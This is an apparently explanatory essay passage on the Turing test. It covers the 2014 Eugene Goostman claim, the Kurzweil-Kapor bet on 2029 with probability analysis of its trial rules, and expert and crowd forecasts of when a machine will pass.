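The best-known claim of a pass came from a separate event. On 7 June 2014, sixty years after Turing's death, the University of Reading ran a test at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges held five-minute conversations with five chatbots and 25 humans, according to The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight*. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced ten of the judges that it was human. The organisers announced this as the first pass ever in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014).

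They had applied the 30% rule. Aaronson's *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News* rejected that rule as a misreading of Turing's forecast.

Other critics objected to Goostman's persona, a boy who speaks English as a second language. Kurzweil disputed the organisers' claim that the test was "unrestricted", since this persona in effect restricts the conversation. Judges will excuse the boy's ignorance and his odd phrasing. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) points out that Loebner contestants had long used characters with built-in excuses, as well as the ELIZA tricks that Goostman relied on. Persona prompts for language models have since revived this use of characters. When Kurzweil talked to Goostman, it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word, a fault that Hutchens had taken care to avoid in 1996.

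As Knibbs observes in *Ray Kurzweil is still waiting for a computer to beat the Turing Test*, Kurzweil had a financial reason to be lenient because he had bet on a pass by 2029. His opponent, Mitch Kapor, agreed with him about Goostman. According to the Long Now Foundation, Kapor answered "Not at all" when asked whether the test had been rigorous enough to settle the bet.

The small number of judges was another weakness. Goostman fooled ten of the thirty judges, or 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 53%. If its true rate had been 25%, Elbot's score in 2008, it would still have fooled ten or more judges about 20% of the time. The event also included five chatbots, which gave five chances of a lucky result. In the 2008 Loebner final, Goostman had fooled only one judge of twelve.

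WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014) called the denunciations "a bit odd" and compared the result to a weaker football team's win on penalties. Goostman did meet the organisers' own pass mark. If the judges were average and the 33% was not luck, it also arguably did what Turing had forecast for about 2000, some fourteen years late. But its designers had built a character for short conversations with indulgent interrogators, not for a strict test.

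### How much effort the prize attracted

The Loebner Prize is evidence that small directed efforts are not enough to pass a strict test, at least with the methods available from 1991 to 2019. It is much weaker evidence about large efforts, because it never attracted one. Even at $5,000 a year, twenty-nine first prizes total only $145,000, enough to employ one programmer for a few years. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation provided another $80,000 in grants for the first contest. The silver and gold prizes might have justified more work, but only for someone who thought they were winnable.

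Contestants did not work only for the money, so labour is a better measure of effort. Salon (2003) reports that more than 40 programs entered in 2002, a record at the time. If 40 programs had entered in each of the 29 years, and each had taken one person a full year, the total would be 40 × 29 = 1,160 person-years, or about 39% of the 3,000 that Turing thought the job would take. The true figure must be far lower, since some contests had only a few entrants and many contestants entered the same program year after year.

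The work also didn't accumulate as Turing had imagined. His sixty programmers were to write parts of a single program, whereas Loebner contestants competed with one another and mostly started from scratch. They could share the transcripts, which Hutchens used to learn which tricks worked.

More money would have paid for more scripts and stored replies, which raises q in the rough model above. A large team might have reached the silver prize's 25 minutes this way. A two-hour test would be harder, because no author thinks of the last few per cent of questions. CONVERSE's designers had begun to supplement scripts with a commercial parser trained on large collections of text, a thesaurus network and a dictionary of proper names. They called their approach "big data, small program", and other people had made most of that data for other purposes.

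## The Kurzweil-Kapor bet on 2029

In April 2002, Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on a much harder version of the test than the one used for the Loebner Prize. Kapor said that no computer would pass it by 2029, and Kurzweil said that one would. Loebner contestants were still writing scripts, but Kurzweil expected progress to come from research on computing and the brain, little of it aimed at the test. He thought this research would produce machines as intelligent as people within thirty years.

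The bet was the first on Long Bets, a scheme in which the Long Now Foundation holds money for charity until a long-range prediction comes true or fails. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) names the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as the recipient if Kapor wins and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Wired reported that stakes count as donations from the day of the bet, so both men have already given the money away. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the scheme invests the stakes, and the Long Now Foundation keeps half the growth.

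### Three judges, three foils and one computer

The rules, which Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor, leave many decisions to a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone in their place, and they pick the third member. If they can't agree, the foundation appoints a person with a "middle ground" position. The committee then chooses three judges and three human foils and writes the instructions for everybody.

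In one trial, each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and the foils for two hours each, a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The foils must be strangers to the judges and must answer in as human a way as possible. The foils and the computer don't have to tell the truth about their lives.

The computer must meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges call it human.
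2. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils.

The computer can pass the ranking even if one judge is sure it is the computer. If that judge ranks it 1 and the other two rank it 3, its median rank is 3, which is enough to pass when the foils' medians are 2, 2 and 4.

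The rules do not require the judges to know anything about AI or to be hostile. Kapor had in mind "a smart judge bent on exposing it", but the committee could choose three polite laypeople. It might be able to defend that choice by citing Turing's 1950 paper, which it must follow on whatever the rules leave open, because the interrogator in Turing's forecast is "average". The test's strictness therefore depends on the three judges, whom nobody has publicly named.

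One definition may also cause trouble, because it requires that a foil's intelligence not have been enhanced by machine intelligence, including by "the use of an external computer". This is presumably meant to stop a foil from consulting a chatbot during the interview, but taken literally it would exclude almost everyone alive, so the committee will have to interpret it.

### What a trial can show

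Suppose that the computer fools each judge with probability p, independently of the others. It fools exactly two judges with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³. Its chance of meeting the first condition is the sum:

3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.5 this is 0.50, and at p = 0.2 it is about 0.10.

It would be natural to read p = 0.5 as the mark of a machine that nobody can tell from a human, as in a three-party test. But these judges face four candidates. If they know that exactly one is a machine and can't tell which, they will pick the computer only a quarter of the time. A perfect impostor therefore has p = 0.75 and meets the first condition 84% of the time. At p = 0.5, the judges are catching the computer twice as often as they would by guessing. (The rules don't settle whether the judges will know how many machines there are. Judges who don't know might call all four candidates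 human.)

The ranking is harder to pass. As a simple model, let a judge who sees through the computer rank it last, let a fooled judge put it in one of the other three places at random, and let all the judges rank the foils at random. Counting the cases gives the probability that the computer meets both conditions:

(132p² − 68p³) / 81

| Chance of fooling each judge | Meets first condition | Meets both | Passes at least one of three trials | Passes all three trials |
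|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 6% | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 66% | 3% |
| 0.75 (perfect impostor) | 84% | 56% | 92% | 18% |

A perfect impostor would thus fail a single trial 44% of the time. A pass is better evidence than a failure. If the computer is either a perfect impostor or a poor one with p = 0.2, a pass multiplies the odds that it is perfect by almost ten, while a failure about halves them.

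The judges are probably not independent, since they all question the same computer and compare it with the same foils. A flaw that one judge notices may be obvious to the others. In the extreme case where they always agree, the chance of meeting the first condition is p, which raises the poor machine's chance from 10% to 20% and lowers the perfect machine's from 84% to 75%.

More trials would help, and the rules require at least three per session (72 hours of interviews). But they don't specify how many the computer has to pass. If one is enough, a perfect impostor will almost certainly win the bet for Kurzweil, but if it has to pass all three, it will probably lose. The committee can settle this in its detailed rules, and Kapor and Kurzweil would be wise to press for a decision before anyone sees a result.

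Kurzweil, the other committee members and the foundation may also call sessions before 2029, with a computer of their choice. The foundation doesn't have to hold more than two of these before the final session in 2029. If one passed trial is enough, and the committee runs three sessions of three trials, a machine with p = 0.2 has a 42% chance of passing at some point. Early failures don't count against Kurzweil, so each extra session improves his chances.

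However, he or another committee member would have to pay for any early sessions they call. Each trial takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 of the foils', or 126 hours for a session of three trials. At $100 an hour, a session would cost $12,600, well over half of the total stake. A company that wants to advertise its language model could easily afford this.

### Kurzweil's route to 2029

Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. For the hardware, he multiplied his estimates of the brain's neurons, the connections per neuron and the operations that each connection performs per second:

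10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

Kurzweil expected ordinary silicon circuits to reach this figure before 2020. He thought engineers would be unable to shrink transistors much further by about 2017 and would then build circuits in three dimensions. He pointed out that computing had gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and that its price-performance had grown exponentially throughout.

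According to Kurzweil, researchers work harder to find the next technology whenever the current one approaches its limits, so effort is part of the trend and can't easily change it. An extra research programme would therefore make little difference, whereas doubling the sixty workers in Turing's calculation halves the wait. Kurzweil offered the history of computing as evidence, but a trend that held through five technologies can still fail at the sixth, especially if the sixth costs far more to develop.

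Kurzweil considered software the harder half. He planned to work out how the brain operates and copy its methods. Researchers had already modelled two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he expected their work to speed up as the human genome project had. He predicted that within 20 to 25 years (2022 to 2027), scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from close up. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, as summarised in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, adds that scanning tools were doubling their resolution every year and that the ability to model the brain lagged only slightly behind the data.

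That last step is the weakest part of his case. Measurements can double every year while understanding barely improves, because a complete map of a region's connections doesn't explain what the region does. The number of modelled regions is also a poor measure of how good the models are.

Kurzweil answered the objection that the brain is too complicated to copy by arguing that engineers would need to reproduce only its compact initial design. He calculated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information about that design, whereas the brain has around 100 trillion connections. The genome can't list them all, so most of the detail must come from partly random wiring and from experience. The 23 million bytes equal 184 million binary digits, less than a fifth of the storage Turing asked for in 1950.

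But a short design can still be hard to find, just as a short combination to a safe can be. Kurzweil relied on brain scanning to find the design, so the genome argument would not make up for a delay in scanning.

The last stage, education, resembles Turing's proposal for a child machine, but Kurzweil expected his machine to learn hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person. Electronic circuits were already about ten million times faster than the brain's signals. Once the machine had mastered basic language, it would read all human literature and millions of websites. At a thousand times human speed, a sixteen-year education would take about six days, so designers could try many machines instead of the three that fit into Turing's fifty years.

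Kurzweil claimed that no set of tricks, and no method simpler than human intelligence, could pass a properly designed Turing test, so he used one date for both human-level intelligence and a pass. Someone who rejects the claim could expect a machine to pass before reaching human-level intelligence, by imitating people well enough, or after, if it becomes as capable as a person before it learns to seem like one.

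### Kapor's objection from experience

Kapor thought the date was impossible to predict because the test has no fixed subject. A judge may ask about art, science, personal history or relationships, and about how one bears on another. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, which he thought mostly tested recall of facts, but not one combining ideas as imaginatively as a person does.

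His main argument concerns where human knowledge comes from. As Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, sets it out:

1. People learn primarily by experience, through their bodies, senses and emotions. Book learning comes on top of this.
2. Most of what they learn in this way is *tacit*: they know it without being able to put all of it into words, and nobody has written it down.
3. A computer that learns from books will therefore never acquire it.
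4. A judge who asks about such experiences will notice that it is missing.

Kapor expected a machine educated in a library to resemble a savant, with enormous knowledge and conspicuous gaps. He thought what it "does not know and cannot know" would reveal it as a machine.

The second and fourth steps are in tension. The judge sees only text, so the judge can't test for knowledge that the human foils can't put into words. Any knowledge they can put into words when asked may already be written down, or a machine may be able to infer it from related writing.

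Kapor's argument therefore depends on knowledge that people can express but rarely do. A judge might ask which hand moves first when you take off a tight jumper, or what you do with your tongue while threading a needle. A person can try it and report back. There are presumably a great many questions like these, but a machine can say that it has never noticed, as a person might. To identify the machine, the judge would need a clearly wrong answer, and probably several.

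Kapor had two further reasons for doubt. The first was that AI researchers had a record of overly optimistic predictions. In the 1980s investors put money into *expert systems*, programs that apply hand-written rules in one specialised field, and lost it when the programs proved too rigid. The second was that he distrusted the comparison between brains and computers. Earlier scientists had compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the computer comparison to be abandoned as that one had been. Nobody knew whether information processing in the brain's networks could account for thought on its own, particularly since hormones regulate emotion and emotion affects thinking.

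Kapor could win the bet even if his argument is wrong, because machines might be able to learn everything that matters from text but take until 2030 to do so. Kurzweil could likewise win without anyone having understood the brain.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, agreed with Kapor that emotion is central and called responding to it the most complex thing people do. But he argued that emotions arise mainly in the brain, where engineers can study them, and that the hormone system is far simpler than the brain and adds little. On consciousness, he argued that the Turing test measures performance, so a machine only has to talk about itself and its feelings as a person would, whether or not it feels anything.

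Kurzweil dismissed the failure of expert systems as irrelevant, since he was not proposing to build one. He held that human intelligence consists mostly of recognising patterns rather than applying rules, and that future machines would organise themselves as brains do.

Kurzweil found the point about tacit knowledge the most compelling. He conceded that most experience is not book learning, but answered that machines would also learn by having real or virtual bodies, dealing directly with people, and observing huge numbers of human interactions over the web. This answer makes his forecast more demanding, because it also requires robotics or convincing virtual reality by 2029.

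Kurzweil also admitted that a machine has to invent a human past, while a human foil can use a real one. Most people can't defend an invented past for long, so a machine would have to exceed human intelligence to pass, and Kurzweil was betting that one would.

The reply ends with a calculation about the pace of progress. Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and he concluded that the next thirty years would bring as much as 140 years at the rate of 2002. The figure comes out if each decade gets the rate reached at its end:

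10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 8 = 140 years

If the rate grows smoothly instead, the total is about 101 years. Both totals depend on the doubling, and "progress" has no agreed unit of measurement. Computing performance can be measured, but no one can tell from its trend how much performance a convincing conversation requires.

### Which premises held

The hardware premise has held up well. In an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), Kurzweil said computation per dollar had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, which is about 56 doublings, or one every eighteen months. That average is slower than the yearly doubling he described in 2002, though in his theory the pace increases over time. He also argued that large language models could not have appeared without this growth, and he is very probably right.

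His figure for the brain was a poor guide to how much computation a machine needs during a conversation. A language model performs roughly two operations per adjustable number for each word or piece of a word it produces. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, which met the 50% mark in fifteen-minute games, that is about 8 × 10¹¹ operations each time. At two words a second, faster than most people type, the model needs less than a ten-thousandth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second that Kurzweil attributed to the brain. Training it took far more computation, but engineers can spread that over months and many machines.

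Kurzweil was wrong about how the software would be developed. Engineers designed today's language models without scanning a brain. They built networks of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, and trained them to continue text. In an October 2024 interview, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent talks, he predicted that tiny robots would enter the brain in the 2030s. He had originally expected such robots to make the AI itself possible, but now wanted them for connecting people to it.

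On a broader reading, Kurzweil was right about an important part of how machines would learn to converse. He rejected hand-written rules, expected systems to organise themselves through learning, and thought that such a system could educate itself by reading an enormous amount. Kapor had singled out this last idea as the one that would fail. Language models learned to converse mainly from text, well enough to pass as human for five and fifteen minutes. Even Kurzweil seems to have underrated text, since he answered Kapor by promising machines with bodies. However, the evidence on how far text can replace a body is mixed, and a short game gives a judge little time to look for the gaps that Kapor described.

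Kapor rightly doubted that engineers would understand the brain in time, but he shouldn't have treated this as a strong reason to doubt the date, because he considered one route closely and didn't allow for another.

Kurzweil's prediction that no tricks would be enough to pass the test is still unsettled. The models that passed short tests needed persona prompts, which are a trick, though Kurzweil could answer that those tests were not properly designed. If a model passes two-hour interviews while remaining clearly worse than people at ordinary work, he will win the bet, but his claim that passing requires human-level intelligence will be false.

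### What the two men have said since 2024

Kurzweil has not changed his date. At a conference in Barcelona in March 2025, he said that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2029 and that some people now expected it sooner. La Nación's May 2026 article *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* gives the same year for the Turing test and reports second-hand that he thinks it may be conservative. He likes to contrast his forecast with a Stanford conference in 2000. As he remembers it, several hundred experts there agreed that machines would get that far but expected it to take a hundred years.

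When the TWiT interviewer asked Kurzweil about the bet, he complained that the Turing test was not well defined. He had expected people to dispute claims of a pass for about five years before generally agreeing. He thinks the disputed claims have begun and that by 2029 everyone will accept that machines have passed. The first part fits what has happened. In June 2026, for instance, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had convinced people they were human. But by 2014 Kurzweil had already predicted a long run of doubtful claims, so he deserves only modest credit for the timing.

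He also said a machine must still "dumb itself down", because one that did four days' work in 40 seconds would give itself away. It also needs a consistent personality, which he said machines had not quite achieved. A persona prompt can fairly easily get a machine to dumb itself down, but a consistent personality is harder to fake for two hours.

Kapor does not appear to have commented publicly on the bet since 2024. He wrote in 2002 that he looked forward to comparing notes with Kurzweil in 2029, and he has no obvious reason to reopen the argument before then.

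Nobody appears to have arranged a trial, and the bet's page on Long Bets lists no session or result. Forecasters nonetheless favour Kurzweil, giving him an 85% chance in an October 2025 copy of a Metaculus question by Barnett (2020). He wins only if a computer passes under the bet's own rules before the end of 2029, so general agreement that machines have passed would not be enough. The rules provide for a final session that year and exempt it from the requirement that whoever calls a session pays for it, but they don't specify who pays instead. If nobody pays, and no computer has passed in an earlier session, Kapor wins by default.

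## The 2009 expert survey with and without extra funding

Kurzweil believed that an extra research programme would hardly change the date of a pass, because his computing trend already included research effort. In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), or AI as versatile as a person. They asked when a machine would pass the Turing test, and how the answer would change if the field received an enormous sum every year. Most respondents thought the money would make little difference, for reasons unrelated to exponential growth.

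### Twenty-one respondents and four milestones

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine summary by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), lists eleven academics among the respondents, six of them doctoral students. The others were six people who led research at information technology or independent AI organisations, two researchers at major corporations, an administrator at a non-profit and a software patent attorney. All but four of the respondents were actively doing AI research.

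The questionnaire covered four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing the human level. For each, respondents gave the years by which they thought a machine would have a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of reaching it, plus a best estimate. Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, traces this format to an earlier survey of experts on how aerosols affect the climate. The surveyors then emailed individual follow-up questions, which 18 of the 21 respondents answered, according to Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

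The questionnaire did not specify the rules of the Turing test. When some participants asked, the surveyors advised them to think of a one-hour test, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute test with tricks. They gave this advice aloud and only to some people, so the others may have had any version in mind.

### How to read 2020, 2040 and 2075

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The first date is the eleventh of the 21 answers to the 10% question, sorted from earliest to latest. The other two medians were found separately, and the middle answer may come from a different person each time. The three dates together may therefore not match any one respondent's opinion, but they give a fair picture of a typical one.

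This typical respondent expected a wait of 31 years, with a one in ten chance that it would last 11 years or less and a one in ten chance that it would last more than 66. The range stretches further on the late side, which is sensible because the wait has no upper limit but can't be shorter than zero.

The forecast did not fail when 2020 went by without a pass, since it gave that outcome a 90% chance. But the typical respondent should then have moved the later dates back. Suppose that nothing else had changed this person's mind by 2020. The remaining probability was 90%, and half of that is 45%, so the new median is the year by which the old forecast gave a chance of

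10% + 45% = 55%

On a straight line between 2040 (50%) and 2075 (90%), that year is about 2044. The same method gives the chance that the 2009 forecast implied for a pass by 2026:

10% + (6/20) × 40% = 22%

A language model that passed the recommended one-hour test in 2026 would be early by the standards of the survey, though not astonishingly so.

Individual best guesses differed widely. Two 2010 blog posts discuss the results, both with the same title as the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* In one, a reader of the article counted 15 of 21 respondents who expected a pass by the 2040s. In the other, one of the respondents read the article's chart as showing that 42%, presumably nine people, expected a pass within ten to twenty years.

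With only 21 answers, the survey gives a rough estimate at best of what a larger field would predict. If the respondents had been a random sample of that field, a 95% confidence interval for its median would run roughly from the sixth-earliest answer to the sixteenth. At least nine people chose dates up to about 2030, and only 15 chose dates before 2050, so the interval would cover at least 2030 to 2050. The respondents were not a random sample, which adds further uncertainty.

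### A hundred billion dollars a year

For the funding question, respondents had to imagine that AGI research and development received $100 billion a year, but some read $1 billion because of a misprint. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $100 billion pays for 500,000 people and $1 billion for 5,000. In 1950 Turing estimated that the programming would take 3,000 person-years, which by simple division is about two days' work for 500,000 people. But respondents' dates with the extra money were only a few years earlier. Shortening a 31-year wait by five years requires progress only about a fifth faster.

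The misprint makes this result harder to interpret because the pooled answers mix responses to two funding amounts, $1 billion and $100 billion. A shift of a few years would suggest that money is quite useful if it came from $1 billion, but that extra money soon stops helping if it came from $100 billion.

Many respondents thought that AGI depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated and capable researchers. One wrote that it "requires more theoretical study than real investment." This is a good argument against buying more equipment, but a weaker one against hiring more theorists, because more theorists would have more chances of finding the right idea. The argument is strongest if nearly everyone capable of a breakthrough is already looking for one. That was probably untrue in 2009. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of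 the survey, acknowledges that human-level AI occupied "only a fraction of the field's efforts".

Another respondent argued that people would build AGI with tools developed from earlier ones, and that each generation of tools needs time to mature, even in a crash programme. This sets a firmer limit on how much funding can speed up the work, because the steps have to happen in order, as in the education of Turing's child machine.

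Other respondents expected funders to misdirect the money. Several thought that massive funding would delay AGI, because many scholars would turn to "making money and administration" instead of research. One feared that the money would corrupt the field and suppress dissent in the long run. Several pointed out that well-funded projects built around a single paradigm had failed before, citing the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme of the 1980s to develop computers based on logic.

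The Fifth Generation's failure is much stronger evidence against backing a single approach than against spending heavily on many approaches. The journal version likewise describes the experts as sceptical of massive funding, "especially if it is concentrated in relatively few approaches." Several respondents therefore preferred to give modest sums to a variety of groups.

The respondents had reason to worry about choosing the wrong approach, since they disagreed about which was right. The questionnaire listed several techniques, including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. Probability theory did best, but no technique had strong support from more than a few respondents, and a majority favoured combining several. Today's language models are neural networks, so a funder who had put $100 billion a year into probability theory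 would probably have backed the wrong technique. Spreading the money would have supported some of the researchers working on neural networks.

The respondent with the blog estimated what such a plan would cost. He called $100 billion "a little rich" and thought that the right people could develop AGI in ten years for well under $500 million. But a government wouldn't know who the right people were, so he proposed spending at least four times as much, $2 to 4 billion over the decade. Many teams would start with $10 to 30 million each, and the most promising would get more as results came in. He thought such a project would "almost certainly" succeed, so he believed that money could bring the date forward, even with less per year than the misprinted question offered. But his plan also relied on what others would spend on electronics, computer science and narrower AI in the meantime, which his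 budget left out.

Goertzel and colleagues argue that the respondents were very likely sincere in their scepticism, because they stood to gain most from extra funding. They probably were sincere, but their interests were more mixed than that. Someone with an unfashionable approach gains from small grants to many groups and may lose from a crash programme that a rival directs.

A later survey casts doubt on the small effect of money. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees of three AI conferences how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited computing power, and 51.2% said progress would be at least twice as fast. If progress had been twice as fast from 2009, the median date of 2040 would have moved to the mid-2020s. Money buys computers, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless researchers had come to expect more from computing power. They may well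 have, since neural networks trained with large amounts of computation produced many of the advances between the surveys. The questionnaire may also have encouraged high answers, because the same page showed a graph of the computation behind leading AI systems doubling every three and a half months.

Neither survey measured the effect of research aimed specifically at passing the Turing test. Respondents in 2009 considered funding for AGI in general, and nobody asked them what would happen if part of it went toward making a machine seem human.

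### Is a Nobel Prize easier?

Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last, or at the same time as other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of passing the Turing test, doing third-grade work and producing Nobel-quality science. The surveyors noted that, by analogy with people, Nobel-quality science should take machines much longer than conversation, since people learn to converse before third grade and hardly any win a Nobel Prize.

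Some of them expected a machine to win a Nobel Prize before one passed the Turing test. One argued that a machine able to pass would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought it would need the same kinds of intelligence as a prize-winning machine and would also have to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. The respondent with the blog observed that people get bored, wander off the task and care about sexual attraction, all of which would probably make a machine worse at science. Imitating these traits is therefore extra work, and Goertzel and colleagues wrote that there was no compelling reason to spend time and money on it.

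The argument is right that disguise is an additional requirement, but this would make the Turing test come later only if the test also required everything that Nobel-quality science does. It doesn't, because most human foils couldn't do such science and no interrogator would expect them to. A machine that converses about as well as an ordinary person and is mediocre at research has little superiority to hide. Disguise has also proved easy in short games, where a persona prompt was enough.

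Respondents also had different tests in mind. The respondent with the blog had always assumed that the interrogators would understand psychiatry, brain function and AI well enough to expose an inferior machine fairly quickly. Such interrogators would make the Turing test a late milestone. Another respondent who imagined a friendly chat with a layperson could reasonably expect it to be the first milestone, even if the two agreed about the future of AI.

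The third-grade milestone was similarly ambiguous. One respondent expected it to come first because advances in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as the child. Slightly fewer respondents expected the third-grade milestone within ten to twenty years than expected a Turing test pass (38% against 42%), a difference of only one person in the group of 21. This puzzled the blogger, who suspected that ELIZA had impressed too many of the respondents.

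### A hopeful sample

People who attend a conference on building AGI probably think it is possible. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect them to be optimistic: hopeful researchers are more likely to enter the field, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But their work is the closest to the question, so they may also know the most about it.

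Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a large difference of this kind. One of the three conferences they surveyed, on human-level AI, included the 2018 meeting of the AGI series. Its attendees gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than those at the two mainstream conferences. For systems able to do at least 90% of the tasks that people are paid for, the regression implies that they expected to wait about half as long, if its logarithms are natural. If the attendees of AGI-09 were optimistic by the same factor, a broader group of researchers would have given a median wait of 62 years instead of 31, or a date of about 2071.

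An earlier poll shows no such gap. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among both AGI conference attendees and the 100 most-cited AI authors. But only 29 of those 100 authors replied, and those who took the idea seriously may have been more willing to answer. The 2009 survey is probably biased towards early dates, but these results leave the size of the bias unclear.

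Participants in AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, were much less hopeful than those at AGI-09. Kurzweil told them to expect a machine that could pass the Turing test within 25 years, and many disagreed. An informal poll asked when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never", while the other 18% expected it sooner. Three years later, 15 of the 21 respondents at AGI-09 expected a machine to pass the Turing test within about forty years.

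Part of this gap comes from the question's wording. "Every aspect" of intelligence might include consciousness, and someone who thinks machines will never be conscious could still expect one to pass as human in a text conversation. The poll is also poorly documented, and nobody seems to know how many people answered. Many of them were probably students, although Goertzel and colleagues describe them as handpicked academic researchers. Goertzel and colleagues also write that their own results broadly agree with the poll, but the agreement is weak: some people in both groups expected human-level AI by about the middle of the century.

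### The record of such forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined how people had forecast AI since the 1950s. Of the 257 predictions in their database, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between the experts' forecasts were common.

The most common forecast was that AI would arrive in about twenty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala suspect that experts and non-experts choose their dates in much the same way, and that recent forecasts contain the same errors as the failed ones. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan,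 which counts against the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

The evidence that experts have no advantage is weaker than it sounds. With groups of 62 and 33, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Similar predicted waiting times also don't imply similar accuracy, since most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. The wide disagreement among experts is a stronger reason to doubt their forecasts, because most of them must be badly wrong whichever date turns out to be right.

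The AGI-09 median of 31 years lies outside the popular range, but that is weak evidence that the respondents avoided the habit, because many of them chose ten to twenty years.

Armstrong and Sotala also explain why expertise might not help. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI is predicting a unique event and may wait decades for the result. A strong reputation doesn't make up for the lack of feedback. Armstrong and colleagues later judged that the founders of AI, who made their predictions in 1956, should have been far more reliable than the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticised the field, but Dreyfus did much better.

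Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between two ways AI might arrive, *grind* and *insight*. Grind is a large amount of work of a known kind, such as making a video game, and managers can estimate reasonably well how long it will take. Insight is a new idea, and its timing is hard to predict. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. AI is harder still, because nobody can state which insight is missing.

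Many of the AGI-09 respondents doubted the value of money because they thought AGI required new ideas. If they were right, they were predicting when new insights would come, and the 55 years between their 10% and 90% dates may have been too narrow a range. If AGI instead mostly required steady work on known ideas, their dates are more trustworthy, but $100 billion a year should have brought those dates forward by much more than a few years.

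## Crowd forecasts of a long adversarial test

The experts at AGI-09 filled in a questionnaire once, and nobody scored their answers. Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can forecast, keep their questions open for years, publish the conditions that will settle them and reward accurate forecasters. One Metaculus question concerns a two-hour test in which expert interrogators try to expose the machine, which is about as strict as any version that people have forecast. In October 2025 the crowd's median forecast for a pass was 10 May 2029.

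### How a crowd arrives at one date

A Metaculus user who answers a "when" question enters a whole probability curve over future dates. The site then averages the curves, giving recent forecasts more weight. If forecaster i puts a probability of Fᵢ(t) on the event happening by date t, and has weight wᵢ (the weights add up to one), the crowd's probability is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

The headline date is the median, the date when F(t) reaches 50%. Metaculus also gives the middle half, which runs from the 25% date to the 75% date. A wide middle half may mean that every forecaster is unsure, or that confident forecasters disagree with each other.

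For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of the individual probabilities instead of the average. If eight of ten forecasters give an event a 90% chance and the other two give it 10%, the median is 90%, but the average is 74%. A sceptical minority therefore has more influence on a date than on a yes-or-no probability.

Manifold users trade shares using play money called mana (Ṁ). A share pays Ṁ1 if its outcome happens, so someone who thinks an outcome is 70% likely should buy at any price below Ṁ0.70. Buying pushes the price up, and Manifold treats the price as a probability. People with more mana or more confidence can move the price further, whereas Metaculus users have roughly one vote each.

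### Expert judges and a lenient pass mark

The Metaculus question on the long test, which opened in July 2022, has four main conditions:

1. The machine talks with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
2. All judges and all human foils are experts on current AI and on how it fails.
3. The judges try their best to unmask the machine, and the foils try their best to show that they are human.
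4. At least half of the judges rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the foils.

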